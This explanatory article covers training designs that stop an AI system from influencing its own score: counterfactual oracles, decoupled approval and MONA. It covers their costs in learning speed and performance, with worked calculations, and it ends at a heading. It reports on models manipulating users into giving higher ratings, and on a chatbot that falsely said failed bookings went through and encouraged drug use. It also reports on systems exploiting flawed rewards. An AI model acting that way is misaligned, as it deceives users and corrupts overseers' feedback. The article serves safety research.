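# What counterfactual and decoupled feedback cost in learning speed and performance

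## The feedback designs and the kinds of cost

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a person or a program scores what it did, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers have used it to train game-playing programs and chatbots. It works as intended only if the system cannot affect its score except by doing the task well, and outside games that condition often isn't met.

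Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, illustrate the failure with an automated personal assistant. To make the assistant useful, its developer regularly asks the user how satisfied they are and trains the assistant to raise that rating. The assistant can do so by helping the user, or by gradually changing the user into someone who gives high ratings out of habit or whose preferences simple rules can satisfy. Training reinforces both equally because they produce the same rating.

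Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that language models can learn to manipulate the users who rate them. They trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds, it was telling users that a failed booking had gone through and encouraging drug use in users who wanted encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such tactics, the chatbot learned to pick out those users and treat the rest properly. The experiments did not test real users, but a small minority of them probably rates this way too.

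Several training designs stop a system's behaviour from affecting its own score, so the system gains nothing by trying to influence that score. This slows learning or lowers performance, and the effect differs from design to design.

### How feedback changes a system

An episode is one complete run of a task, such as a conversation or a game of Go. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose actions, and it assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. The reward is the number that scores an action or an episode. In a modern system the policy is a neural network, and a gradient update is a small change to the network's internal numbers, calculated from the latest rewards. If a reply earned a high reward, the update makes similar replies slightly more probable. Training consists of many such updates.

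Each update is estimated from a limited sample of episodes, and the estimate can be wrong because of variance or bias. Suppose reply A deserves 7 points and reply B deserves 6. If raters' scores vary randomly by three points from day to day, a handful of ratings may put B ahead, but the average of several thousand will put A ahead. This random error is variance, and more data reduces it. Now suppose B flatters the raters and gets two extra points every time. This consistent error is bias. B's average settles at 8, and more ratings only increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

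### Three places to cut the link

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, began with an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. It can still influence the world through what people do after reading its answers. Switching it off before anyone reads an answer would remove any gain from influence, but an oracle that never receives a score has no incentive to answer well. Their counterfactual oracle receives a score only when nobody reads its answer. With a small probability ε, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from people and sends it to an automatic scorer. If the question was about a company's share price in three months, the scorer waits three months and compares the answer with the actual price. In every other episode, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer. This cuts the link from the answer, through its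 readers, to the score, but the protection holds only as long as the answer cannot influence the automatic scorer.

Decoupled approval trains a system on feedback about an action drawn independently of the one it performs. Approval is an overseer's judgement of how good an action is, including its expected later effects. In the usual, coupled arrangement, the overseer judges the action the system took. If that action also interfered with the rating channel, for instance by pressing a button that adds points, the extra points go to the action that caused them. The difference between the feedback the overseer gave and the feedback the learner receives is called corruption. Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents already allowed the overseer to judge an action other than the one taken, and Uesato and colleagues made the two independent. In each situation, the policy draws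 two actions. The system performs one, the overseer judges the other (the query action), and only the feedback on the query action changes the policy. Pressing the button still adds points, but they go to an action drawn independently of the button press, so they don't favour pressing it. This argument is exact when the corruption shifts the ratings of all query actions by the same amount.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so it will reinforce a first step that earns nothing by itself but makes a later score easy to inflate. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, instead trains each action only on its own immediate feedback. Because that alone would produce a short-sighted system, the overseer adds foresight approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without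 looking at what the action led to. David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, said in an interview with Filan (2025) that this should work because the preparatory steps of a scheme to inflate the score usually look odd to a person, who will rate them below ordinary work even without spotting the scheme.

The three designs would score the personal assistant differently. Under the first, its score would come from replies that the user never received. Under decoupled approval, the user would rate a reply that the assistant had not acted on. MONA would still score the reply that the user read, but would give it no credit for raising later ratings by making the user more pliable. Flattery within a single reply would still earn a high rating, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not solve that problem. Decoupled approval has a similar gap. A user has to read a reply to rate it, so a flattering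 query could raise its own rating, which would violate the assumption of equal corruption.

### What the cuts cost

The most obvious drawback is fewer scored episodes, meaning episodes whose results update the system. This affects the counterfactual oracle, which learns only from answers that are erased before anyone reads them. If the probability of erasure, ε, is 1 in 100, about 99 in 100 episodes leave the policy unchanged. Raising ε speeds up learning but leaves people with fewer answers to use.

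Decoupled approval can use feedback from every episode, but corrupted ratings make each update noisier. When an action corrupts the ratings, the corruption affects the rating of an unrelated query action, so over many updates it favours no particular action. If some actions raise the ratings of queries about themselves, the corruption no longer cancels out and the updates become biased. Uesato and colleagues call these actions self-aggrandizing, and they consider their own assumption, which rules such actions out, too strong for many real settings.

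A third cost is missing information about consequences. An overseer who may not look at outcomes cannot reward an action whose merit they did not foresee. The standard example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first took it for a blunder and later thought it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues expect that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted the example because commentators did not dismiss the move once they had seen it. He thought some openings that Go programs introduced would be better examples, since a person may have to play them forward ten moves to see why they work. Lindner agreed that a panel of experts debating Move 37 might plausibly have approved it. How much is lost therefore depends on how well overseers can recognize a good action, which is easier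 than inventing one.

The counterfactual oracle is scored only on episodes in which nobody reads its prediction, so its training contains no information about how people change their behaviour after reading one.

The overseer's labour is the fourth cost. Ordinary training can often use feedback that takes little labour, such as the result of a game or the thumbs-up that users give a chatbot, but approval requires somebody to judge individual actions. Uesato and colleagues point out that decoupling may make the judgement harder, because the overseer has to imagine the effects of an action the system never took. For foresight approval, Farquhar and colleagues consider using sources as expensive as prediction markets and entire research projects. The counterfactual oracle replaces the overseer with an automatic scorer, but people still have to do the work that makes scoring possible. To score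 an answer about whether a medical treatment works, for example, somebody has to test the treatment without having read the answer.

More episodes make up for a low share of scored ones and average out noise, but they don't correct bias or supply consequences that the feedback never contained. Fixing those problems requires better feedback, which usually means more labour when the feedback is human judgement.

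### Observed reward and intended performance

Whether any of this counts as a loss depends on whether one measures observed reward, which is the score used in training, or intended performance, which is how well the system does the task its designers meant. In Go the two coincide, because the rules define winning. For the personal assistant they diverge as soon as changing the user raises ratings more than helping does. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, the reward rose during training while the chatbot's conduct got worse. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the model before training on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language, so a developer who looked only at the reward and those tests would have seen an improvement.

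A training method can earn less observed reward than another and still perform better. In one of the MONA experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code that earned reward for passing those tests. Training with MONA produced lower observed reward than ordinary training but better code, as measured by separate high-quality tests. The lower reward was almost inevitable, because ordinary training maximizes the total reward across both steps and MONA does not. Lindner told Filan that his team saw a trade-off between safety and performance only when they measured performance by observed reward, and that this reward was in some way misspecified in all their cases.

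This result supports only limited conclusions because the researchers built environments with an exploitable flaw in the reward, and a method that doesn't exploit the flaw will tend to do well there. When the reward is accurate, as in Go, any fall in observed reward is also a fall in intended performance.

How well decoupled feedback appears to perform depends as much on the comparison system as on the score. Uesato and colleagues scored all their agents on true reward, whatever feedback had trained them, and compared the decoupled agents with two others. One was an ordinary agent that could tamper with its feedback. The other had direct access to the true reward, which a real-world developer would not have. The decoupled agents did far better than the first and somewhat worse than the second. The comparison came at the end of long training runs, so it measures the agents' final performance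 and doesn't show how quickly they learned.

### Training and performance competitiveness

A developer willing to accept slower learning or worse performance still has to compete with rivals who are not. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divides competitiveness into two parts. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the distinction but calls the first part implementation competitiveness. Hubinger considers competitiveness because doing nothing is perfectly safe but doesn't prevent less safe systems from being built, and neither does a safe design that cannot compete.

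Noise, the overseer's labour and a shortage of scored episodes mostly threaten training competitiveness, because a developer can in principle pay to overcome them. Bias and missing information threaten performance competitiveness, because they can make the finished system worse no matter how long it trains. These categories overlap, since a noisy design also produces a worse system if the developer cannot afford to finish training.

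Hubinger saw considerations for and against training on approval. Judging behaviour is generally easier than producing it, so approval could be a richer signal than demonstrations and make training more efficient. A system that maximizes approval might also produce ideas that no human would have had, but it might equally learn to produce bad ideas that sound convincing. If those ideas fail quickly in use, the developer can measure the loss. If they take a long time to fail, the system will look more competitive than it is when compared with its rivals at release.

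## Learning only from answers nobody reads

The developer of a counterfactual oracle chooses the erasure probability ε. A higher ε makes the oracle learn faster but leaves people fewer answers to read. Even the best choice leaves some loss, and the size of that loss depends mainly on how many questions people ask.

### One episode

Take again the question about a company's share price in three months. Call the actual future price F and the oracle's answer o. Once the oracle has answered, a random draw settles whether an erasure takes place. After an erasure the reward is S(F, o), the automatic scorer's comparison of the answer with the price, and otherwise it is zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke put both cases into one formula:

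R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here E is the erasure, and I_E equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

S must be a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is highest when the oracle reports the true expectation of F. A common choice is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². If the price is equally likely to be 10 or 20, an answer of 15 has an expected score of −25, while an answer of 12 has an expected score of −34.

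The factor I_E multiplies every answer's expected reward by ε, so the best answer is the same whether ε is 1% or 50%. An oracle that already had all the relevant information would perform just as well with a small ε. Real systems start without that information and improve only through scored episodes, so they learn more slowly when ε is small.

The draw has to come after the answer, and the oracle must not be able to predict it. Otherwise the oracle could answer well when it expected an erasure and carelessly the rest of the time.

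Over T questions, the oracle gets about εT scored episodes, and users lose the same number of answers. With a million questions and an ε of 1%, that is about 10,000. Users cannot recover a lost answer by asking another oracle, because the first oracle would then have to account for the effect of the second one's answer. The scores also arrive late. An oracle that answers 10,000 questions a day about prices three months ahead will have given about 900,000 answers before it receives its first score. Any forecaster that learns from real outcomes faces this delay, with or without erasure.

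### The best erasure rate

This illustrative calculation assumes a learning curve in which the average answer has an excess error of C/√n after n scored episodes. Excess error is the error beyond what a fully trained oracle would still make, and C reflects how hard the subject is. Averaging usually removes random error at this square-root rate, so four times the data halves the excess error. Each lost answer harms the user by v, measured in the same units as the error.

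By question t, the oracle has had about εt scored episodes, and its excess error is C/√(εt). Summed over all T questions, this comes to about 2C√(T/ε). The lost answers cost vεT, so

total loss ≈ vεT + 2C√(T/ε)

Raising ε increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is least where its derivative with respect to ε is zero, which happens when vT = C√T × ε^(−3/2). Solving for ε gives

ε = (C/v)^(2/3) × T^(−1/3)

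At this rate the total loss is 3C^(2/3) × v^(1/3) × T^(2/3). One third of it comes from lost answers and two thirds from error.

The table sets C and v to 1, so losses are measured in units of one answer's value. The last column gives 2√T, the loss if every episode could be scored and its answer still read.

| Questions asked | Best ε | Answers lost | Units of error | Total loss as a share of all value | Loss with free scoring |
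|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 200 | 30% | 63 units (6%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 20,000 | 3% | 2,000 units (0.2%) |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.3% | about 63,000 units (0.006%) |

At a million questions, the oracle loses 3% of its total value. Many developers might accept that, although it is 15 times the loss with free scoring. At a thousand questions, the loss is 30%, which would be hard to accept for most purposes. As the number of questions grows, the loss shrinks as a share of total value but grows relative to the loss of a rival that learns from every answer, from about 5 times as large at a thousand questions to 47 times at a billion.

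A developer does not need to find the best ε exactly. At a million questions, using double or half the best value raises the total loss by less than 15%. A tenfold error matters much more. At ε = 0.1% the loss rises from 30,000 units to about 64,000, nearly all of it from slow learning. At ε = 10% it rises to about 106,000, nearly all of it from lost answers.

The results are more sensitive to the assumptions about learning. If the subject is harder and C is 10, the best ε at a million questions rises to 4.6% and the loss to 14%. The square-root curve can also overstate the loss, because it assumes that a user's loss is proportional to the size of an error. If the loss instead grows with the square of the error, so that small errors hardly matter, the excess loss in simple estimation problems falls as C/n, and the total at a million questions drops below 1%. The sum also slightly overstates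 the loss because it counts errors in erased answers, which harm nobody.

### What mathematicians have proved

Research on label-efficient prediction supports the general form of this trade-off. In this problem, a forecaster guesses the elements of a sequence one at a time. It sees the true value, called the label, only when it asks, and it can ask a limited number of times. Its regret is its total error minus that of the best fixed predictor, chosen with hindsight. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) proves matching upper and lower bounds on the regret for a given number of labels, so no method can improve on the rate.

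With k labels over T rounds, the regret is of order T/√k, the standard rate that *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) takes as its starting point. Setting k = εT gives √(T/ε), which matches the illustration's error term up to a constant factor.

Label-efficient prediction limits the number of labels but doesn't charge for them. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) adds a charge to a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses among actions whose rewards it does not know. Each reward the learner observes costs c. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025) write in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* that this charge changes the regret from order √T to order T^(2/3). They also cite a lower bound of order c^(1/3) × T^(2/3) for a learner that pays to see the reward of the action it chose. If c is replaced with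 v, the value of a lost answer, this bound depends on v and T in the same way as the illustration.

Partial monitoring is the general theory of learners whose feedback may not reveal how well they did. In some of these problems, the learner gets the information it needs from actions it would take anyway, and it can keep its regret to order √T. In others, it can get the information only through an action that itself adds to regret, and no method can guarantee regret better than order T^(2/3). A variant of label-efficient prediction belongs to this harder group, as does the counterfactual oracle when each erasure leaves the user without an answer.

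The bounds in these theorems hold for the worst possible sequence, while the illustration assumes steady progress. Baudry and colleagues prove that when the environment is stable and one action is better than the rest by a clear margin, the total loss, including payments for observations, grows at most logarithmically with T. The learner soon has strong evidence for the best action and pays for few further observations. An oracle that chooses among a handful of distinct answers in a stable world might therefore lose much less than the table suggests.

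Regret also compares the forecaster with a fixed set of predictors, not with the truth. If every predictor in the set is poor, a forecaster with low regret can still give poor answers. A neural network does not choose from a short fixed list, so the theorems do not directly bound its error.

The theorems also assume that the forecaster's guesses cannot change the sequence it is predicting. Once people read an oracle's answers, those answers can change the world, including the questions the oracle is asked later. In label-efficient prediction, the forecaster decides when to ask for a label, but an oracle must not be able to choose which of its answers are erased.

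Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that the average regret per round can fall to zero even if the number of labels grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, but with so few labels it falls far too slowly to be useful. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, and with k = 14 labels, 1/√k is still about 27%.

### Zero reward or no update

Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula assigns a reward of zero to every episode in which people read the answer. The training program can either update on that zero as a result or skip the update. The oracle's incentives are the same either way, because nothing it tells its readers can raise its reward, but the number of updates it needs is very different.

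Suppose a recurring question has two possible answers, one with a true score of +0.5 and the other −0.5, and each individual score has a random error of about 3 points. If the program updates only on scored episodes, 36 scores for each answer make the gap between them twice the standard error of each average. If it also records a zero for every unscored episode, and only 1% of episodes are scored (ε = 0.01), the average rewards shrink to +0.005 and −0.005, which is a hundredth of the former gap. The standard deviation of a single reward shrinks only to about a tenth, from 3 points to 0.3, because it falls with the square root of ε. Each update then has a tenth of the former signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio for the average grows with the square root of the number of updates, so the program needs about 100 times as many updates to separate the answers equally well, or some 3,700 for each answer.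 In general, for a small ε, it needs about 1/ε times as many.

Only about 37 of those 3,700 updates come from scored episodes. In this example, the zeros waste computation, but users lose no further answers because of them. The simplest training methods multiply each update by the reward, so a zero leaves the policy unchanged.

The result is worse when the scores are not centred on zero. Suppose the two answers deserve 7 and 6. Each reward is then either zero or roughly 6 or 7, depending on the random draw, which is unrelated to the answer's quality. To detect the same gap with the same confidence, the program needs roughly 20,000 updates for each answer, about 200 of them scored. Skipping still requires only 36 scored episodes. The extra scored episodes are a loss to users because nobody could read those answers.

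When the score is minus the squared error, the highest possible score is zero, so the zero recorded for every answer that people read is the score of a perfect answer. These zeros don't favour one answer over another in the long run, since the draw doesn't depend on the answer's content, but they hide the differences between answers. Shifting all the scores by a constant would remove much of the unwanted variation, but the right constant differs between questions and changes as the oracle improves.

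Skipping the update avoids all this. Armstrong and O'Rourke in effect skipped it in their experiment with 26 fictional companies, since their network learned only from erased episodes. Their learning curve counts only those episodes, so with ε at 1%, every 500 episodes on its axis would correspond to about 50,000 questions from users.

### Rare questions

In the illustration, all questions are alike, so each score improves every later answer. Real questions come in types, and some types are rare. If ε is 1% and people ask a certain type of question 100 times, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of those episodes is scored. People would have to ask it about 300 times for a 95% chance of at least one score, and the system would learn very little from just one.

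The loss depends on how much learning about one type of question helps the oracle with others. Suppose a million questions consist of 10,000 types, each asked 100 times, and scores for one type don't help with the rest. The formula then applies to each type separately, with T equal to 100. The best ε rises to about 22%, and the loss rises from 3% of the total value to 65%. Even if every answer could be both scored and read, the loss would be 20%, because the oracle would have only 100 examples of each type to learn from.

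A neural network can usually apply much of what it learns from one question to related ones, just as someone who has forecast the profits of many retailers knows something about a retailer they have never studied. But people may most want an oracle's help with questions that closely resemble few others, such as the effects of a new kind of medical treatment. For such questions, the total number of questions the oracle answers is a poor measure of how well it has learned.

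### Resemblance to ordinary labelling

Paul Christiano thought the design was less strange than it looks. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he starts from the normal way to build a supervised learning system, which learns from examples labelled with correct answers. Developers collect and label examples, train the system and put it to use. This commonly goes wrong because the world changes and the examples go out of date, or because the examples contain accidental patterns that do not hold in use. The remedy is to keep collecting data after release and to make the training examples as similar as possible to the real cases, ideally by drawing them at random from those cases. If labelling is expensive, developers label only a small fraction of them.

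Counterfactual oversight, Christiano's name for this approach, labels a random subset of cases, chosen after the system has answered. If the system can't predict the selection, it can't treat the labelled cases differently, so a system that behaves well on them must also behave well on the rest. Christiano thought most present applications didn't need such a strong guarantee, and he expected researchers to find substitutes that required fewer resources. He valued the approach mainly as evidence that, for very powerful systems, an almost perfectly robust solution exists that requires relatively few resources.

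Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, applied the same reasoning to oracles in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. He reads "erasure" as meaning only that the current episode has become a training episode. The people who produce the label may look at the question, but the oracle's answer must not influence what they do. The comparison with supervised learning also supports skipping the update when an episode has no label, since a supervised system does not train on unlabelled cases as though their labels were zero.

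If Dai and Christiano are right, the low share of scored episodes is largely a familiar problem. A company that pays people to check 1% of its system's outputs gets labels just as rarely. But in ordinary labelling the user can usually keep the answer while somebody else checks it, whereas the oracle's user has to give it up, because reading it might change the outcome that provides the label. In the illustration, ordinary labelling at a rate of 1% would still result in 20,000 units of error, and the checkers would have to be paid. Erasure also deprives the user of 10,000 answers.

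Some answers can be scored even if people read them. Reading a rainfall forecast doesn't change tomorrow's rainfall, so a developer could let people read every forecast and still score each one against the weather. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions of this sort for their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe and is scored even though people read its choice. A developer could also reserve erasures for questions whose outcomes depend on what people read. Mistaking one of those questions for a rainfall-type question would restore the incentive that the design was meant to remove.

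Christiano also expected the supply of labels to be manageable. He tentatively judged, without measurements, that a sophisticated learner using both labelled and unlabelled data would need about as much data as one using no labels at all. This is plausible where the questions themselves reveal a lot about the subject, and less so where only the outcomes do.

### Training before release

Much of the loss in the illustration comes from starting with an untrained oracle. A developer can first train it on old questions with known outcomes, which withholds no answers from users. Suppose there are 10,000 such questions, each as informative as a scored episode. With C equal to 1, the excess error then starts at 1%. If the oracle learned nothing more, the loss over a million questions would be 10,000 units, a third of the loss for an oracle that learns from scratch at the best erasure rate. On these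 assumptions, erasures after this training are not worth making, because each one loses a full unit and, even at the very start, reduces later errors by only about half a unit in total.

If the developer has no old records, it can create some by erasing every answer for a while. In the illustration, erasing the first 6,300 answers and none afterwards gives a total loss of about 19,000 units, compared with 30,000 for a constant erasure rate. Early scores are more useful because they improve more of the later answers.

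Both plans assume that the world stays the same. If the relation between questions and outcomes changes, an oracle without further erasures keeps giving outdated answers, and nobody has an unbiased record of how far off it is. Continued erasures fix this, but slowly. If the oracle needs 100 new scores to adjust and ε is 1%, it will answer about 10,000 questions before it has them. A developer who chooses a low ε because the oracle is well trained therefore also slows its recovery from a change. Dai warned that an oracle built with current techniques might perform very badly while it was still adjusting, possibly in harmful ways.

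### More information from each erasure

One erasure can score several answers at once. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the formula for m questions in a single episode:

R = I_E × (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(F_m, o_m))

Erasing m answers together improves the trade-off only if some of the questions are ones nobody needs answered. If users want all m answers, the erasure that produces m scores also hides m useful answers. Suppose instead that the oracle answers nine extra questions alongside each real one and learns as much from each of them as from the real one. An erasure then yields ten scores and hides only one useful answer. In the illustration with a million questions, the best ε drops to just under 0.5% and the total loss falls from 30,000 units to about 14,000.

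That is the best case. Ten questions about the same industry in the same month are affected by much of the same luck, so their scores give less information than the scores of ten unrelated questions. The extra questions also need outcomes that the automatic scorer can check. These outcomes are cheap to get when they are already in public data, such as share prices, and expensive when somebody has to run a test.

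Varying the erasure rate can also reduce the number of labels needed. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) studied a forecaster that adjusts its probability of collecting a label from round to round. When one of the experts it draws on is clearly better than the rest, it needs only about √T labels over T rounds, or around 1,000 in a million. In the worst case, the number of labels is still proportional to T. In their simulations with 50,000 rounds and 225 experts, the forecaster's regret was only slightly higher than that of one that received every label.

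An oracle's developer could likewise erase answers more often where the oracle has had little practice. Erasing 20% of the answers to a question type that people ask 100 times would yield about 20 scores and leave almost no risk of never scoring that type. The developer could also erase valuable answers less often. If the oracle learned about each question type only from questions of that type, then under the formula for the best ε, the developer would erase answers a quarter as often when they were worth eight times as much.

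But the erasure rate must not depend on the answer. In the earlier example, the share price is equally likely to be 10 or 20, so the honest answer of 15 has an expected score of −25 and an answer of 12 has an expected score of −34. If an answer of 15 led to erasure 10% of the time and an answer of 12 only 1% of the time, the expected rewards would be −2.5 and −0.34. Training would then favour the worse answer because it leads to erasure less often, unless the developer corrected the scores with importance weights. For the same reason, the oracle's stated confidence is a poor basis for setting the rate. The developer should set it from the question alone, before the oracle answers.

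Varying the erasure rate by type of question also weakens Christiano's guarantee. The scored answers are a fair sample of everything people read when all questions have the same rate, but when rates differ, they are a fair sample only within each type. The guarantee doesn't cover a type whose answers are never erased, so some of the most valuable answers must still be erased, even though users will least want to lose these.

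### Erasure inside a model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposed an oracle that never withholds an answer from its users. A learning system uses records of past events to model how the world responds to what people see on the oracle's screen. A separate planning system then uses an altered version of that model, in which people always see a blank screen. It looks for the answer that would best predict the outcome in this imaginary world, and the oracle displays that answer in the real one.

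In the illustration, this would mean that no answers are lost. The system could also learn from every episode, including those in which people read the answer, because every episode contains some evidence about how the world works. It would still try to predict what would happen if nobody read its answers.

The difficulty is now in building the model, which has to predict what follows a blank screen. The screen is never blank in normal operation, so the records contain no examples. Holtman points out that the original design solves this problem with its random erasures, which he interprets as a special type of exploration (actions a system takes in order to learn). He suggests that a more sophisticated learning system could instead use episodes in which people received the answer to a different question. If that answer revealed nothing about the current question, it was equivalent to a blank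 screen.

This works better when the questions are unrelated. An answer about rainfall in Norway probably tells investors nothing about a Brazilian bank, so when the question is about the bank, an episode with that answer can be treated as if the screen had been blank. But an answer about one car maker may well affect the shares of another. If people ask about the same company every day, few records will be free of the oracle's influence, and the learning system will have to estimate that influence and remove it. Any error in the estimate introduces a bias that more records of the same kind will not correct.

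A developer could detect such a bias by erasing a few real answers and comparing the model's predictions with the outcomes. This check generally needs far fewer erasures than training an oracle from scratch. The number depends on how small an error the developer needs to detect. If single outcomes vary randomly by 10 points around the prediction, the developer needs about 100 erasures to measure the average error to within 2 points, and about 400 to measure it to within 1 point. For types of question that people rarely ask, the developer may not be able to get even that many.

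## Accuracy when the answer is read

With enough scored episodes, a counterfactual oracle learns to predict accurately what happens when nobody reads its answer. Its best answer is E(F|E), the expected value of the outcome F given the erasure E. If users read the answer and people act on it, the outcome may be different. A better choice of ε brings the oracle to E(F|E) sooner but does not change this difference.

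### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke built their experiment to illustrate the difference. A neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its input told it only which company the question was about. If an erasure hid the prediction, company number i made a profit of 26 − i, so profits ran from 25 down to 0. If investors and consumers saw the prediction, it partly confirmed itself:

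profit = 0.7p + 0.6o

Here p is the profit the company makes when nobody reads the prediction, and o is the prediction. The network's error went to zero on erased episodes, but not on episodes where people read the prediction.

The formula shows where that second error settles. A fully trained oracle predicts p, and the company then makes 0.7p + 0.6p = 1.3p, so the prediction is too low by 0.3p. For example, a company that would have made 6 makes 7.8. The average of p² over the 26 companies is 212.5, so the mean squared error is 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1. The typical miss is therefore about 4.4, while profits average 16.25 when the prediction is read. This error is a bias, so more scored episodes do not reduce it.

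Publishing a corrected number doesn't remove the error either, because the public reacts to the new number. If the developer sees profits 30% above the predictions and publishes 1.3p instead, the company makes 0.7p + 0.78p = 1.48p. The only prediction that is still right after publication is the self-consistent one, where o = 0.7p + 0.6o. This gives o = 1.75p, so announcing 10.5 causes a company that would have made 6 to make 10.5.

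An investor can still correct the published prediction privately by multiplying 6 by 1.3 to get 7.8. This figure is right as long as everybody else reacts to the published 6. Past records of predictions that people read are enough to work out the factor of 1.3, provided the public's reaction stays the same.

### A loss or the intended protection

Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted the oracle to ignore the effects of its answers. They argue that the worst questions for an oracle scored on read answers are those where giving an unlikely answer makes it likely to be true. In a variant of their experiment, the oracle names the company that will make the highest profit, and this publicity raises that company's profit by 30%. Six companies would make from 20 to 25 if the answer went unread, and any of them would make the most if the oracle named it. An oracle scored on read answers could therefore name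 any of the six and be right, while one scored on erased answers has to name the company that would make 25.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that this protection produces an answer to the wrong question. The answer assumes that nobody reads it. Once somebody does, that assumption is false, and the answer describes the wrong situation if the outcome depends on what the reader believes. Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much they invest. A forecast that doesn't account for their reaction leaves out part of what she wants to know.

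A warning is useful when it forecasts what would happen if nobody read it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) discusses a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads officials to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low. In the paper's simplified version, officials act whenever the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and acting always works. No forecast that officials read can then be right, because they prevent the cases if it is high and don't act if it is low. A counterfactual oracle would forecast many cases, since that is what would happen without the forecast. In every episode where officials read its forecast, the error would be the worst possible, and officials would prevent an outbreak.

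How much the gap matters therefore depends on what the reader wants to do. An official deciding whether to intervene needs to know what will happen without intervention, while an investor deciding whether to buy shares needs to know the profit the company will actually make. It also depends on how many people read and believe the answer. The 0.6 in the company formula describes a public that follows the oracle closely. If only one small investor read the prediction, the company's profit would hardly change, and the gap would almost disappear.

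Even when an oracle's answer is a warning, people may still act if it is erased, because the erasure removes only that answer. If officials would have imposed distancing anyway because hospitals were filling up, E(F|E) includes the effect of that decision.

Accuracy is also a doubtful measure of quality when the answer is read. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people chose between one box and two over five rounds, and after each round they learned what an AI had predicted. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose significantly because the participants changed their behaviour. The system never updated its predictions, but an observer who saw only the results could have concluded that it was good at predicting people.

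### Questions that are hard to score

An automatic scorer can check a share price forecast, but not an answer whose quality becomes clear only when a person reads it, such as a business plan or a legal argument.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can learn from the results of acting on its answer. They suggest asking it which of several research projects is most promising, then funding its choice along with another project picked at random. The oracle's reward is how much better its choice turns out than the random one, and this judgement can be entirely subjective. A counterfactual oracle cannot learn this way, because funding its choice would let the hidden answer affect the world.

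A developer can turn some open-ended questions into predictions, for example by asking what plan a particular expert would write in a week instead of asking for a plan. After an erasure, the expert writes a plan without seeing the oracle's version, and a program measures how closely the two match. Each scored episode takes a week of the expert's time, and a perfect prediction is no better than the plan the expert would have written. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai describes Christiano's counterfactual oversight as this kind of human imitation.

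Questions that require a test, such as whether a medical treatment works, are especially expensive. A hospital that asks about 10,000 possible treatments with ε at 1% has to run about 100 trials. Since the random draw cannot depend on the answer, some of these trials may test treatments that the oracle has just predicted will do harm, and nobody is allowed to see that prediction. The hospital would have to screen out dangerous treatments by other means first, so the oracle would never be trained on the treatments for which a reliable warning would be most valuable.

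### Several oracles at once

E(F|E) excludes only the oracle's own influence. Suppose three firms run counterfactual oracles on the same 26 companies, each with its own random draw at ε = 1%, and the public reacts to the average of the predictions it can see. When a draw hides the first oracle's prediction, people can nearly always still read the other two, so the first oracle learns to predict 0.7p plus 0.6 times the others' prediction. The others learn in the same way, and all three settle at about 1.75p, the self-confirming forecast that erasure was supposed to rule out. Together they raise profits by 75%, even though no oracle gains anything from its own influence.

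The firms could score only the episodes in which all three predictions stay hidden. If each firm independently hides its prediction 1% of the time, that happens once in a million episodes (0.01³). To raise that to one in a hundred, each firm would have to erase about 21.5% of its answers, and about half of all questions would then be missing at least one of the three answers.

A shared random draw that hides all three answers together restores the rate of 1%. Users then have no substitute when the answers are hidden, whereas with independent draws at 1% they would almost always have another oracle's answer. The firms would also have to recognize when their customers had asked the same question. Each would be tempted to break the agreement, because a firm that answered while its rivals were silent could win their customers. If one did, its answers would affect the outcomes the others were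 training on.

### Scoring the answers people read

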